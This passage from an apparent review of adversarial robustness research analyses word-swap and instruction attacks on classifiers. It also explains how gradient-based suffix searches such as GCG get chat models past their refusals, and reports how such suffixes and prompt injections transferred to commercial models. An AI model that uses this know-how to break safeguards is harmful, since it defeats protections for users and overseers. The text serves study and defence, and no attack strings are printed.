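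Some of the most striking figures may also rest on very few examples. The texts BERT-Attack generated against Vicuna succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-3.5 on the second MNLI set. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of texts behind this figure, but GPT-4's error rates for three other attacks in the same row are 38.46%, 76.47% and 81.82%. These match 5 out of 13, 13 out of 17 and 9 out of 11, though larger samples with the same proportions would fit too.

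Even if all the labels were right, the results wouldn't show why Alpaca is a better surrogate than BERT. Alpaca differs from BERT in most of the ways that other chat models do, but it was also trained on GPT-3.5's responses, which could have made it behave more like GPT-3.5. Separating these explanations would take a test that keeps the original texts, limits, and human checks the same and changes only the surrogate.

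### Attacking the instruction

An attacker can alter a prompted classifier's instruction as well as the text it classifies. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered only the instruction and left the film reviews and other test items unchanged.

If *P* is the instruction, *x* a test item and *y* its correct answer, the attack looks for an altered instruction *P′* that makes the model *f* do as badly as possible across a whole data set:

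maximise the sum of *L*(*f*(*P′* + *x*), *y*) over all pairs (*x*, *y*)

Here *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the plus sign means placing one text before the other. A standard TextFooler attack has to find a new edit for each review, while one altered instruction can make the model's answers wrong for all of them. The search takes a lot of computation because the attack runs through the data set about 100 times on average to produce one altered instruction.

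Zhu and colleagues adapted seven attack methods to alter instructions. TextBugger and DeepWordBug misspell words, while TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace them. Two sentence-level methods add random characters or a phrase such as "and true is true". The last method imitates speakers of six other languages by using instructions translated from those languages into English. The study covers 4,788 altered instructions and 13 data sets, including ones for classification, translation and mathematics.

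Word swaps lowered scores the most, with average performance drop rates across models and data sets of 33% for BERT-Attack and 31% for TextFooler. The rate was 22% for the translated instructions, 21% and 17% for the two spelling attacks, and 11% to 12% for the added phrases. The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, but the detailed results support the lower figures.

The study also shows how much more effective attacks are with access to the target model. Zhu and colleagues ran the attacks directly on ChatGPT, and also gave it the instructions that had lowered other models' scores the most. The table shows how much each approach lowered ChatGPT's scores.

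| Method | Run against ChatGPT | Prepared on Flan-T5 | Prepared on Flan-UL2 | Prepared on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 34% | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| TextFooler | 32% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| TextBugger | 14% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| DeepWordBug | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Direct attacks did more harm in every row. The exact ratios are uncertain because the effect of transferred instructions varied enormously and the two tests didn't use identical sets of instructions. Still, the gap is the clearest evidence in these studies that a static test can badly understate the harm a direct attack would do. Instructions prepared on Vicuna also did less harm to ChatGPT than those prepared on Flan-T5, a much smaller model, so a chat model isn't automatically the best surrogate for another chat model.

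Zhu and colleagues considered a direct attack on GPT-4 too expensive, so they tested it only with instructions made to attack ChatGPT. As they caution, GPT-4's average drop of 8% therefore can't be compared with ChatGPT's 18%. They also write that GPT-4 was more robust on every task, but their figures show larger drops for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT on film reviews and reading comprehension.

| Model | Clean accuracy on film reviews | Drop rate on film reviews | Average drop rate |
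|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 21% | 83% | 69% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 90% | 24% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 93% | 17% | 18% |
| Flan-T5-large | 95% | 4% | 13% |
| Flan-UL2 | 96% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-4, instructions made against ChatGPT | – | 24% | 8% |

The drop rates for the weaker models are hard to interpret. Vicuna scored 21% on average across all the unaltered instructions. The attacks started from the better instructions, but an average so far below chance again suggests unusable answers. Llama 2 Chat handled film reviews well but scored only 15% on question answering and 23% on duplicate questions before any attack, so its average drop of 51% includes tasks it could hardly do. ChatGPT's results are more informative because its scores before the attacks were reasonable on most of the classification tasks.

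An attack on the instruction can also succeed without making the model misread anything. In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 altered instructions together with AdvGLUE's altered texts. On the film reviews, it scored 64% with ordinary instructions, 2% with TextFooler's instruction and 0% with BERT-Attack's. If GPT-4 had only lost the ability to tell good reviews from bad, it would have scored about 50%. A score near zero suggests that it stopped giving the expected labels, or that the new wording reversed or replaced them. Either would break the application, but the result is little evidence of whether GPT-4 understood the reviews.

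Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%. Solved examples also reduced the damage in Liu and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5.

Some alterations change what an instruction means. In an instruction for mathematics problems, BERT-Attack changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the sum", and TextFooler changed it to "calculate the address". A model that added up the numbers when told to "calculate the sum" would be following its instructions. Five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and on average judged at least 85% of them acceptable, but they were lenient. For example, they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as a version of an instruction to resolve a mathematical question.

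When Zhu and colleagues left out the instructions that volunteers had rejected, the average drops from BERT-Attack and TextFooler shrank by only two points each, to 31% and 29%. So instructions with clearly unacceptable wording don't account for most of the effect, at least by the volunteers' standard.

The threat also differs from the one researchers studied on BERT. A person posting a film review normally can't edit the developer's instruction, and Zhu and colleagues present their attacks as imitations of ordinary users' mistakes. But a search that picks the most harmful of many wordings shows how bad a mistake could be, not how bad a typical one is. Developers can also test an instruction before using it and keep it fixed, which they can't do with reviews strangers submit.

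### BERT and small decoders under the same attacks

AdvGLUE++ and PromptRobust do not show whether BERT would do better or worse than a decoder under equal conditions. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* comes closest to a like-for-like comparison, because it fine-tunes encoders and decoders on the same labelled texts and generates new TextFooler and A2T attacks against each model.

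The study's baseline is more useful here than its main results on adapting models from one task to another. In the baseline, each model was trained only on 600 labelled texts from the same task it was then attacked on (hate speech, political bias or gender bias). The figures below are averages calculated from the separate results for the three tasks.

| Model | Type | Weights | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success rate | A2T success rate |
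|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 110 million | 74% | 59% | 35% |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 125 million | 76% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 117 million | 74% | 58% | 30% |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 340 million | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 355 million | 78% | 53% | 28% |
| GPT-2 medium | Decoder | 345 million | 74% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-2 large | Decoder | 762 million | 76% | 57% | 32% |
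| GPT-2 XL | Decoder | 1.5 billion | 78% | 63% | 36% |
| Gemma 2B | Decoder | 2 billion | 75% | 71% | 41% |
| Phi-2 | Decoder | 2.7 billion | 79% | 64% | 36% |

At similar sizes, the decoders were about as easy to attack as the encoders. GPT-2's robustness to TextFooler was between that of RoBERTa and BERT, and GPT-2 medium's was between that of RoBERTa-large and BERT-large. The model families were also trained on different texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction, but it gives no sign that decoders resist word swaps better than encoders.

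The three largest decoders did worst against TextFooler, but either their size or their training method could be responsible. Training updated all the weights in the smaller models, while the largest three were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

The paper concludes that encoders and decoders are about equally robust, with average attack success rates between 42% and 47%. But in its own table, the average over both attacks is 49% for BERT-large and 56% for Gemma 2B. The conclusion holds reasonably well for the models of similar size, but not for the whole set.

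Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. TextFooler succeeded against Gemma 2B 82% of the time on political bias and 53% on hate speech. Attacks on RoBERTa-large had the lowest success rate of any model on hate speech, at 42%, but one of the highest on gender bias, at 74%. A developer choosing between models would need results for their own task. Here too, the original labels may no longer be correct after an attack, because replacing a loaded word with a milder one can remove the bias that the classifier is supposed to detect.

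These models are all fine-tuned classifiers, not chat models answering a prompt. The comparison does show that TextFooler doesn't depend on any special feature of BERT, since a small decoder trained on a few hundred labelled texts is about as vulnerable to it.

Small models' weaknesses can also affect users of large ones, since some services send each query to a small model first and pass only the hard ones to a large model. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, report that such systems lost up to 84.6% of their accuracy under an attack that added optimised strings to the input rather than swapping words.

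### Rewriting guided by a language model

Newer attacks use a language model to write the altered text. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested such attacks on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which they prompted to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. They attacked only texts the model had classified correctly, so their figures are attack success rates in the usual sense.

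In tests by Sultana and colleagues, the older kinds of edits (typing errors, synonyms and simple paraphrases) succeeded at most 1.15% of the time against either model. Rewriting guided by a language model succeeded against GPT-4o in 47% to 97% of cases, depending on the data set. A cheaper variant had success rates of 25% to 92%.

The first of these results doesn't show that TextFooler would fail against GPT-4o. The baseline was PromptAttack, a 2023 method that uses a language model to make its edits. Sultana and colleagues describe those edits as unguided, whereas TextFooler uses the target model's responses to choose its word swaps. BERT also withstood most random word swaps, so the failure of unguided edits against GPT-4o departs less from the earlier findings than it first appears.

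The success of guided rewriting is also hard to compare with results for BERT, because the new method introduces two differences at once. It uses the model's weaknesses to guide its edits, and it has much more freedom in what it may edit. TextFooler replaces single words, so a reader can check every swap against the original. A full rewrite can drop a detail, soften an insult or turn a claim into a question, and a language model then judges whether the meaning is close enough to the original.

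That judge can be too lenient. Sultana and colleagues found that many of the texts the cheaper variant had produced against Llama 3 were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. Llama 3, acting as the judge, had still rated these texts as very similar to the originals, so Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as the judge instead.

Their results for the main variant suggest how much this choice could matter. Every attack in the table targets Llama 3. In one column, Llama 3 also rewrote the texts and judged their similarity, and in the other, GPT-4o did both.

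| Data set | Llama 3 rewrites and judges | GPT-4o rewrites and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 64% | 53% |
| Hate speech | 99% | 93% |
| Toxic comments | 86% | 53% |
| Fake news | 100% | 61% |
| Second spam collection | 61% | 48% |

The success rate was lower with GPT-4o on every data set, by 39 points on fake news. GPT-4o is probably not the weaker writer, so a plausible reason for the drop is that it judges more strictly. The comparison can't prove this, because the writer changed along with the judge, and Llama 3 may be better than GPT-4o at finding its own weaknesses.

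A rewrite tests adversarial robustness only if the original label is still correct, and that varies by task. A message selling fake prizes is still spam after a complete rewrite, as long as it makes the same offer. Whether a message is hate speech depends much more on its wording. If a rewrite replaces a slur with a mild complaint, a classifier that no longer labels the text hateful may be right. So the 97% success rate against GPT-4o on hate speech isn't necessarily stronger evidence of weakness than the 47% on the second spam collection.

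There is still a good argument for allowing loose rewriting. Spammers care whether a message gets through and persuades the recipient, not how many words they change or whether two sentence vectors stay close together. By that standard, TextFooler's limits are artificial, and an attack that can rewrite freely is closer to the real danger. But a high similarity score from a language model doesn't establish that the rewritten message would still persuade the recipient.

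A better check would be to ask people who haven't seen the originals to label the rewritten texts. Researchers could then count only the texts that people still call spam or hateful. Running the same guided rewriting against a fine-tuned BERT, with the same check, would show whether GPT-4o is harder to fool or whether each generation of models has just faced a different kind of attack.

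## Can gradient-based search make a chat model produce what it was trained to refuse?

Gradient-based search can make many chat models produce what they were trained to refuse. In 2023, a search method based on attacks on text classifiers made open chat models comply with most of the harmful requests they would normally refuse. Some of the text it found also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Since then, the same kind of search has worked well on some open models but rarely on others. In a 2026 test with a related goal, text prepared on a small open model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

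### From flipping a label to overcoming a refusal

Someone who swaps words in a film review to fool a classifier has to preserve the review's meaning, but an attacker trying to get past a chat model's refusal can add anything to the message, including gibberish. The model should refuse to help with a violent crime, for example, whatever else the message contains. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that this makes the attacker's goal more clear-cut than in classification.

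Much of the BERT-era definition still applies. Someone alters an input on purpose, and the alteration doesn't change the correct behaviour, which is now a refusal instead of a label. The neighbourhood *N*(*x*) largely drops out, along with its thresholds for similarity and grammar, and only the request itself has to keep its meaning. If the added text makes the model tell a joke instead of fulfilling the request, the attacker gains nothing, even though the model didn't refuse.

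Wrong answer keys, which cast doubt on many word-swap results, are therefore a much smaller problem, but someone has to decide whether each response is actually harmful. A common shortcut counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured a 93.3% success rate that way on a small Qwen model, but only 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the responses. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that its automated judge gave results comparable to the shortcut's, so the size of the error probably depends on the models and the judge.

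The search also needs a number to improve, and no single harmful answer can supply one. Attackers therefore usually aim for a fixed opening in which the model agrees to help, because a model that starts that way tends to continue. If *r* is the request, *s* the added text and *t* the desired opening, the search tries to minimise

*L*(*s*) = −log *P*(*t* | *r* + *s*)

This turns an open-ended task back into something close to classification, with *t* playing the part of the wrong label.

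### Estimating the effect of a swap

TextFooler measures the effect of each swap by submitting the changed text. An attacker who has the model's weights can estimate the effects of all possible swaps at once. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the estimate for single characters and also applied it to words. For replacing token *a* with token *b*, it is

change in loss ≈ (*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*)) · *g*

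Here *e*(*a*) and *e*(*b*) are the two tokens' vectors, and the gradient *g* measures how fast the loss (the model's error) rises as each number in the current token's vector increases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentiment classifier represents each word by two numbers. It subtracts each word's second number from its first, adds up the differences across the review to get *z*, and converts *z* into a probability of "positive", 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). For a positive review, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. In one such review, "good" has the vector (2.0, 0.5), so it contributes 1.5 to *z*, and the other words contribute 0.5 in total. This makes *z* 2.0, the probability 0.88 and the loss 0.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to the vector for "good" is (−0.12, 0.12).

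Replacing "good" with "decent", whose vector is (1.2, 0.7), changes the vector by (−0.8, 0.2). The estimated change in loss is (−0.8 × −0.12) + (0.2 × 0.12) = 0.12. Running the classifier on the new review gives the actual change, 0.19.

| Replacement for "good" | Vector | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | (2.5, 0.2) | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| decent | (1.2, 0.7) | +0.12 | +0.19 |
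| dull | (0.2, 2.7) | +0.48 | +2.00 |

The estimate for "dull" is only about a quarter of the true value. A gradient describes the slope at the current point, so it is accurate only for tiny changes, but replacing "good" with "dull" is a large change with no smaller steps in between. The estimate still ranks the three words correctly because this classifier just adds up contributions. In a real network, where words affect each other through many layers, even the ranking can be wrong.

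The advantage is speed. A 20-token review has about 600,000 possible single-token swaps with BERT's vocabulary, and HotFlip scores them all with one forward and one backward pass through the model.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on an older type of network that read news items character by character. The attack turned 98% of the network's correct answers into wrong ones. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted topic from world news to science and technology. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

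Attacking by swapping whole words was much harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech, one or two swaps flipped only 2% of a sentiment classifier's correct answers. These limits kept the labels valid but also ruled out most of the possible attacks. An attacker trying to overcome a refusal doesn't have to follow them.

### Robust models or weak attacks?

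Even without those limits, the existing methods did poorly at first. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried to make three open models produce specific toxic words. They used two gradient-based attacks: ARCA, a descendant of HotFlip, and GBDA, which replaces the choice of tokens with probabilities it can adjust smoothly. The attacker could add a limited amount of text before or after the user's question.

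| Model | ARCA, text after the question | ARCA, text before | GBDA, text after | GBDA, text before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, not a chat model | 84% | 67% | 16% | 12% |
| LLaMA, without safety training | 61% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Vicuna, with instruction tuning | 8% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Vicuna's figures may be low either because its training had made it robust or because the attacks were too weak to find text that would have worked. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had a solution.

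Each test case used an output that GPT-2 almost never produces after a given phrase, but does produce when the phrase follows a context found by brute force. For instance, GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but a closing bracket becomes likely if the preceding text is "The first name [". The attack then had to find either that context or another one that led to the rare output. Because a solution always existed, any failure was due to the attack.

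ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failure of such attacks does not prove a model is robust, and conjectured that a better attack might make these models produce harmful text.

The test cases were all made for GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. They were also harder, at least for ARCA, than the original task, in which it had made GPT-2 produce toxic words 84% of the time. So the 11.1% doesn't show how many attacks on Vicuna should have worked. But the first experiment also suggests that the attacks were weak. When the added text came before the question, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time against LLaMA, which had no safety training.

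Attacks using images further supported the conjecture. Carlini and colleagues adjusted the pixels of images given to open multimodal chat models and made the models produce the chosen toxic text every time. This showed that some inputs could defeat the models' training, but left open whether any sequence of ordinary tokens could do the same.

### A stronger version of the same search

Zou and colleagues answered that question a month later with an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds a suffix, a string of tokens, to the end of a request and improves the suffix by swapping one token at a time.

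GCG differs from its predecessors mainly in how it uses HotFlip's rough estimate of each swap's effect. HotFlip makes the swap with the best estimate. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method originally used to find prompts for masked language models such as BERT, takes several swaps with the best estimates at one position and runs the model to measure their true effect. GCG does the same with swaps drawn from all positions in the suffix. It also searches for one suffix that works on many requests, and sometimes on several models at once.

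| Target and task | GBDA | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, exact harmful text | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Vicuna 7B, complying with new requests | 6% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, exact harmful text | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, complying with new requests | 0% | 35% | 84% |

For the rows on new requests, Zou and colleagues used each method to find a single suffix on 25 requests, then tested that suffix on 100 others.

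The better search explains only part of this success. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, did as well as GCG at making Vicuna comply with new requests, although it produced the exact text only a quarter of the time. Vicuna was far easier to attack when any compliant answer counted as success. The improved search mattered much more on Llama 2. GBDA failed at almost everything, so an easier goal wasn't enough by itself.

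Zou and colleagues suggest that nobody had managed this earlier partly because research on text attacks had concentrated on classifiers, where the main difficulty was altering a text without changing its correct label. The history of the method fits this explanation, since the search carried over from classifiers to chat models with modest changes once researchers dropped the rules that had made sense for classifying film reviews.

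GCG may depend less on the gradient than its name suggests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model reads) rather than to eliciting refused content. It compared normal GCG with a version that picked its candidate swaps at random, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%.

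Both versions still ran the model to measure each candidate's true effect. Gradients did help Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose attack did much more damage than random character changes. The Qwen3-4B result covers only one small model and two of the study's four task groups, so it doesn't show that gradients are useless in general. But it suggests that keeping the weights private protects a model less than it might seem to, as long as an attacker can query the model often and measure progress.

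### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

Zou and colleagues also tried their suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have. Their introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude, but the detailed results are more mixed.

| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
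|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Best suffix prepared on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix prepared on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Several suffixes, counting a success if any worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest figures come from the last row, which fairly measures what a persistent attacker could do but not how often a given suffix works. GPT-4's rate is 46.9% there and 53.6% elsewhere in the paper, so the 84% can only describe GPT-3.5. PaLM 2's figures also favor the attacker, because Zou and colleagues checked eight responses per attempt and needed only one to comply. The 2.1% applies only to Claude 2. The older Claude Instant 1 was about as vulnerable as GPT-4.

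Even so, a single suffix raised GPT-3.5's rate from under 2% to 47%. Zou and colleagues think this is partly because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT and may have picked up some of its weaknesses. The same may be true of Alpaca, which was a better surrogate than BERT for word swaps aimed at GPT-4. Zou and colleagues propose testing this by training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether transfer improves.

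The researchers told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected these particular examples to stop working. The table therefore describes models and safeguards from 2023.

### What predicts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of four open chat models to find out why some suffixes work on requests they weren't made for. They generated 10,000 suffixes per model, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on the other requests.

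Their explanation uses a model's *refusal direction*, which earlier researchers had identified. To find it, they average the model's internal vectors for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. Adding the result to the model's vectors makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse less. If *v* is this direction, *h* the internal vector for a request and *h′* the vector for the same request with a suffix, then

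push = *h* · *v* − *h′* · *v*

A large push means that the suffix has moved the model's internal state a long way from refusal.

Push was the most consistent predictor of success. With the other measured properties held at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 for Llama 3.2 1B and about 37 for Llama 2 7B Chat. Suffixes worked less often on requests that already pointed strongly towards refusal. This effect was larger than that of push for Vicuna, but was not statistically significant for Llama 3.2. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, and its sign differed between models.

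Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the suffix's success in every model. So a suffix made for a request about fraud isn't much more likely to work on another request about fraud than on one about weapons.

A fine-tuned BERT classifier with two labels has a comparable direction, the difference between the two rows of its final matrix, and an attack flips the answer by pushing the text's vector far enough along it. Refusal in these chat models may therefore work partly like a built-in classifier, which would help explain why methods designed for classifiers can defeat it. The comparison is loose, since a chat model's refusal also depends on what happens in later layers.

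Nearly all of this evidence concerns transfer between requests within one model. Ball and colleagues analysed transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Suffixes made on Llama, the harder of the two to attack, worked on Qwen more often than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama. Push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but successes in the other direction were too rare to analyse. A suffix that works on the harder model may be stronger than the easier one requires, or Qwen may just be easier to attack with any suffix.

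### Results on newer models

Direct attacks on newer open models give very uneven results. With GPT-4o as the judge, Tan and colleagues report a GCG success rate of 62.6% on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, 39.9% on Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On harmful coding requests, the rates were higher, at 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3%. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the three models come from different companies and were trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

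Training probably explains some of the differences between models. When GCG was run directly on each model, it succeeded 77% of the time on a Mistral model and 5% of the time on Llama 3 8B, according to *AnchorRep*, which attributes Llama's resistance to Meta's preference training.

A low success rate can still mean a weak attack, as Carlini and colleagues warned. Tan and colleagues kept their search small to save computation, so a longer one might have done better against GPT-OSS-20B. *Claudini* (2026) reports that the best existing method succeeded 47.5% of the time against a related OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, and that newly designed methods succeeded up to 80% of the time.

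Transferring attacks to commercial models appears to have become much harder. Hofer and colleagues took prompt injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time against larger Qwen models. Among four commercial models from 2025, the rate was below 2% for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparing these rates with those from 2023 is risky because the attacks had a different goal, and a model could resist hidden instructions better or worse than it resists a user's harmful request.

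Qwen3-4B may also be a poor surrogate for GPT-5. It is small and easy to attack, and nothing suggests that it resembles GPT-5 as closely as Vicuna resembled ChatGPT. When Hofer and colleagues instead had a language model write the injections and refine them using GPT-5's responses, the average success rate was still only 4.7%. But over four separate attempts, the attack succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks.

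## Do size, instruction tuning and longer reasoning make models more robust?

Size alone does not reliably make a language model harder to fool, although larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness. The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. Tuning seemed to help Llama 2 when an attacker altered the instruction, but to hurt it when the attacker altered the text to classify. Longer reasoning may also help, but it is hard to test fairly.

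The models in the experiments on size and tuning date from 2024 or earlier, and most have 14 billion weights or fewer.

### Classifiers of very different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked two families of decoders: ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models are well suited to testing the effect of size because they share a training method and the same 300 billion tokens of text. Size and data are harder to separate in Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues estimate that its smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion.

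The researchers replaced each model's output layer with a classification layer and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 labelled examples of one task, much as developers do with BERT. Four of the six tasks use ordinary text: detecting spam, labelling film reviews, judging which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, and judging which is more harmless. The other two are artificial tasks, in which the model decides whether two passwords match or which of two words is longer.

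All three attacks in the study add tokens to the text instead of replacing words. The simplest tries random strings of ten tokens until one works. GCG, the gradient-based search used against refusals, optimises a ten-token string separately for each text. BEAST builds a 25-token string from left to right, keeping the seven most damaging versions at each step.

This design avoids most of the problem of wrong answer keys. In the artificial tasks, the prompt tells the model to ignore anything after the second word or password, so an added string can't change the correct answer. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a sample by hand. Some cases are still debatable. In one harmlessness example, the correct answer was the second conversation, but BEAST apparently added text after it that includes "They say you're too moronic," which a reader could take as part of that conversation.

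Size made a large difference on film reviews, where GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On word length, size gave no protection, even though the largest model was better at the task, answering about 96% of the unaltered questions correctly compared with about 88% for the smallest.

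Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness. Howe and colleagues suspect that the gaps between sizes are smaller in this family partly because the models were trained on a huge dataset, much of it written by larger models.

These results come from attacks that add strings, so they don't show how size affects robustness to word swaps. The evidence on word swaps is mixed. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, the largest fine-tuned decoders were, if anything, easier to fool with TextFooler than the small ones. However, Howe and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues' *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) as finding that robustness to a substitution attack improved somewhat with size.

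Howe and colleagues also tested whether GCG could make the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 answer harmful requests. The models became more robust with every increase in size. They think this is because larger models learn more from safety training, but they did not compare the same models with and without that training.

### The cost of attacking a larger model

Larger models were always more expensive to attack, but part of this is simple arithmetic. Howe and colleagues estimate that a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* arithmetic operations to process one token, and another 4*N* to compute gradients for it. Pretraining a Pythia model on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about

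6 × *N* × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10¹² × *N* operations.

One round of GCG computes the gradient once and then tries 128 candidate strings. For an email of 200 tokens, an invented length, that comes to about

(6 + 2 × 128) × 200 × *N* ≈ 52,000 × *N* operations.

For every Pythia model, a round of GCG takes about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the compute used in pretraining. But a round takes about 1,500 times as many operations on the largest classifier as on the smallest, so an attacker with a fixed compute budget would get far fewer attempts at the large model, even if each attempt were just as likely to work.

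The number of attack rounds needed is a better sign of resistance. Attacks on larger Pythia models consistently took more rounds to reach a given success rate, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of rounds.

Success also rose smoothly as the attacker spent more. If *s* is the attack success rate and *c* the computation spent, the results roughly follow a straight line:

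log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* × log(*c*) + *b*

When *s* is small, this means *s* grows in proportion to *c* raised to the power *a*. With a hypothetical slope of *a* = 0.5, quadrupling *c* would raise the success rate *s* from 1% to about 2%. The slope was usually lower for larger models, so increasing *c* helped the attacker less. There were exceptions, such as BEAST on Pythia's spam classifiers, where larger models had steeper slopes.

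### Size combined with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on adversarial examples. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts, added the altered versions to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. They strengthened the attack as training went on. After five rounds, GCG's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

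Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more computation for larger models that smaller ones reached the same level with less computation in total. Some of the larger models' advantage may also come from starting out more robust, since models of all sizes improved at similar rates.

Size helped more clearly when the attack differed from the one used in training. The training examples all had the added string at the end. When Howe and colleagues inserted the string 90% of the way through the text instead, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected against a string placed at the start.

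Howe and colleagues compared attack and defense by calculating how much computation an attacker would need for a 2% success rate on a single text. For every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training increased the amount the attacker needed, but by less than a factor of two. The balance was better for the defender in larger models. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could become harder than defending it, but this is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion weights.

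### Wrong labels among the examples

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) make a stronger claim for size in *Bigger Is Safer*. They tested 21 pretrained models with 0.1 to 7 billion weights. They gave each model prompts containing four or eight solved examples of a task, such as labelling a text safe or unsafe, and mislabelled some of the examples. They then estimated the largest share of wrong labels at which the model still answered at least 70% of the questions correctly.

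Unlike TextFooler, this attack leaves the text to classify unchanged and doesn't search for the most harmful edit. It also makes the examples wrong on purpose, whereas a synonym swap is supposed to preserve the right answer. The test measures how much misleading examples override what a model learned in training, so a model could pass easily by ignoring the examples. Zhang and colleagues call this "pseudo-robustness" and found it on film reviews, where their smallest Qwen2.5 model withstood many wrong labels largely because it made little use of the examples. They therefore rely mainly on the safety task.

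The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 on that task, with four examples in the prompt.

| Size | Base: accuracy with correct labels | Base: share of wrong labels tolerated | Instruction-tuned: accuracy with correct labels | Instruction-tuned: share tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57% | 0.00 | 84% | 0.37 |
| 1.5 billion | 100% | 0.53 | 97% | 0.40 |
| 3 billion | 100% | 0.60 | 100% | 0.60 |
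| 7 billion | – | – | 98% | 0.57 |

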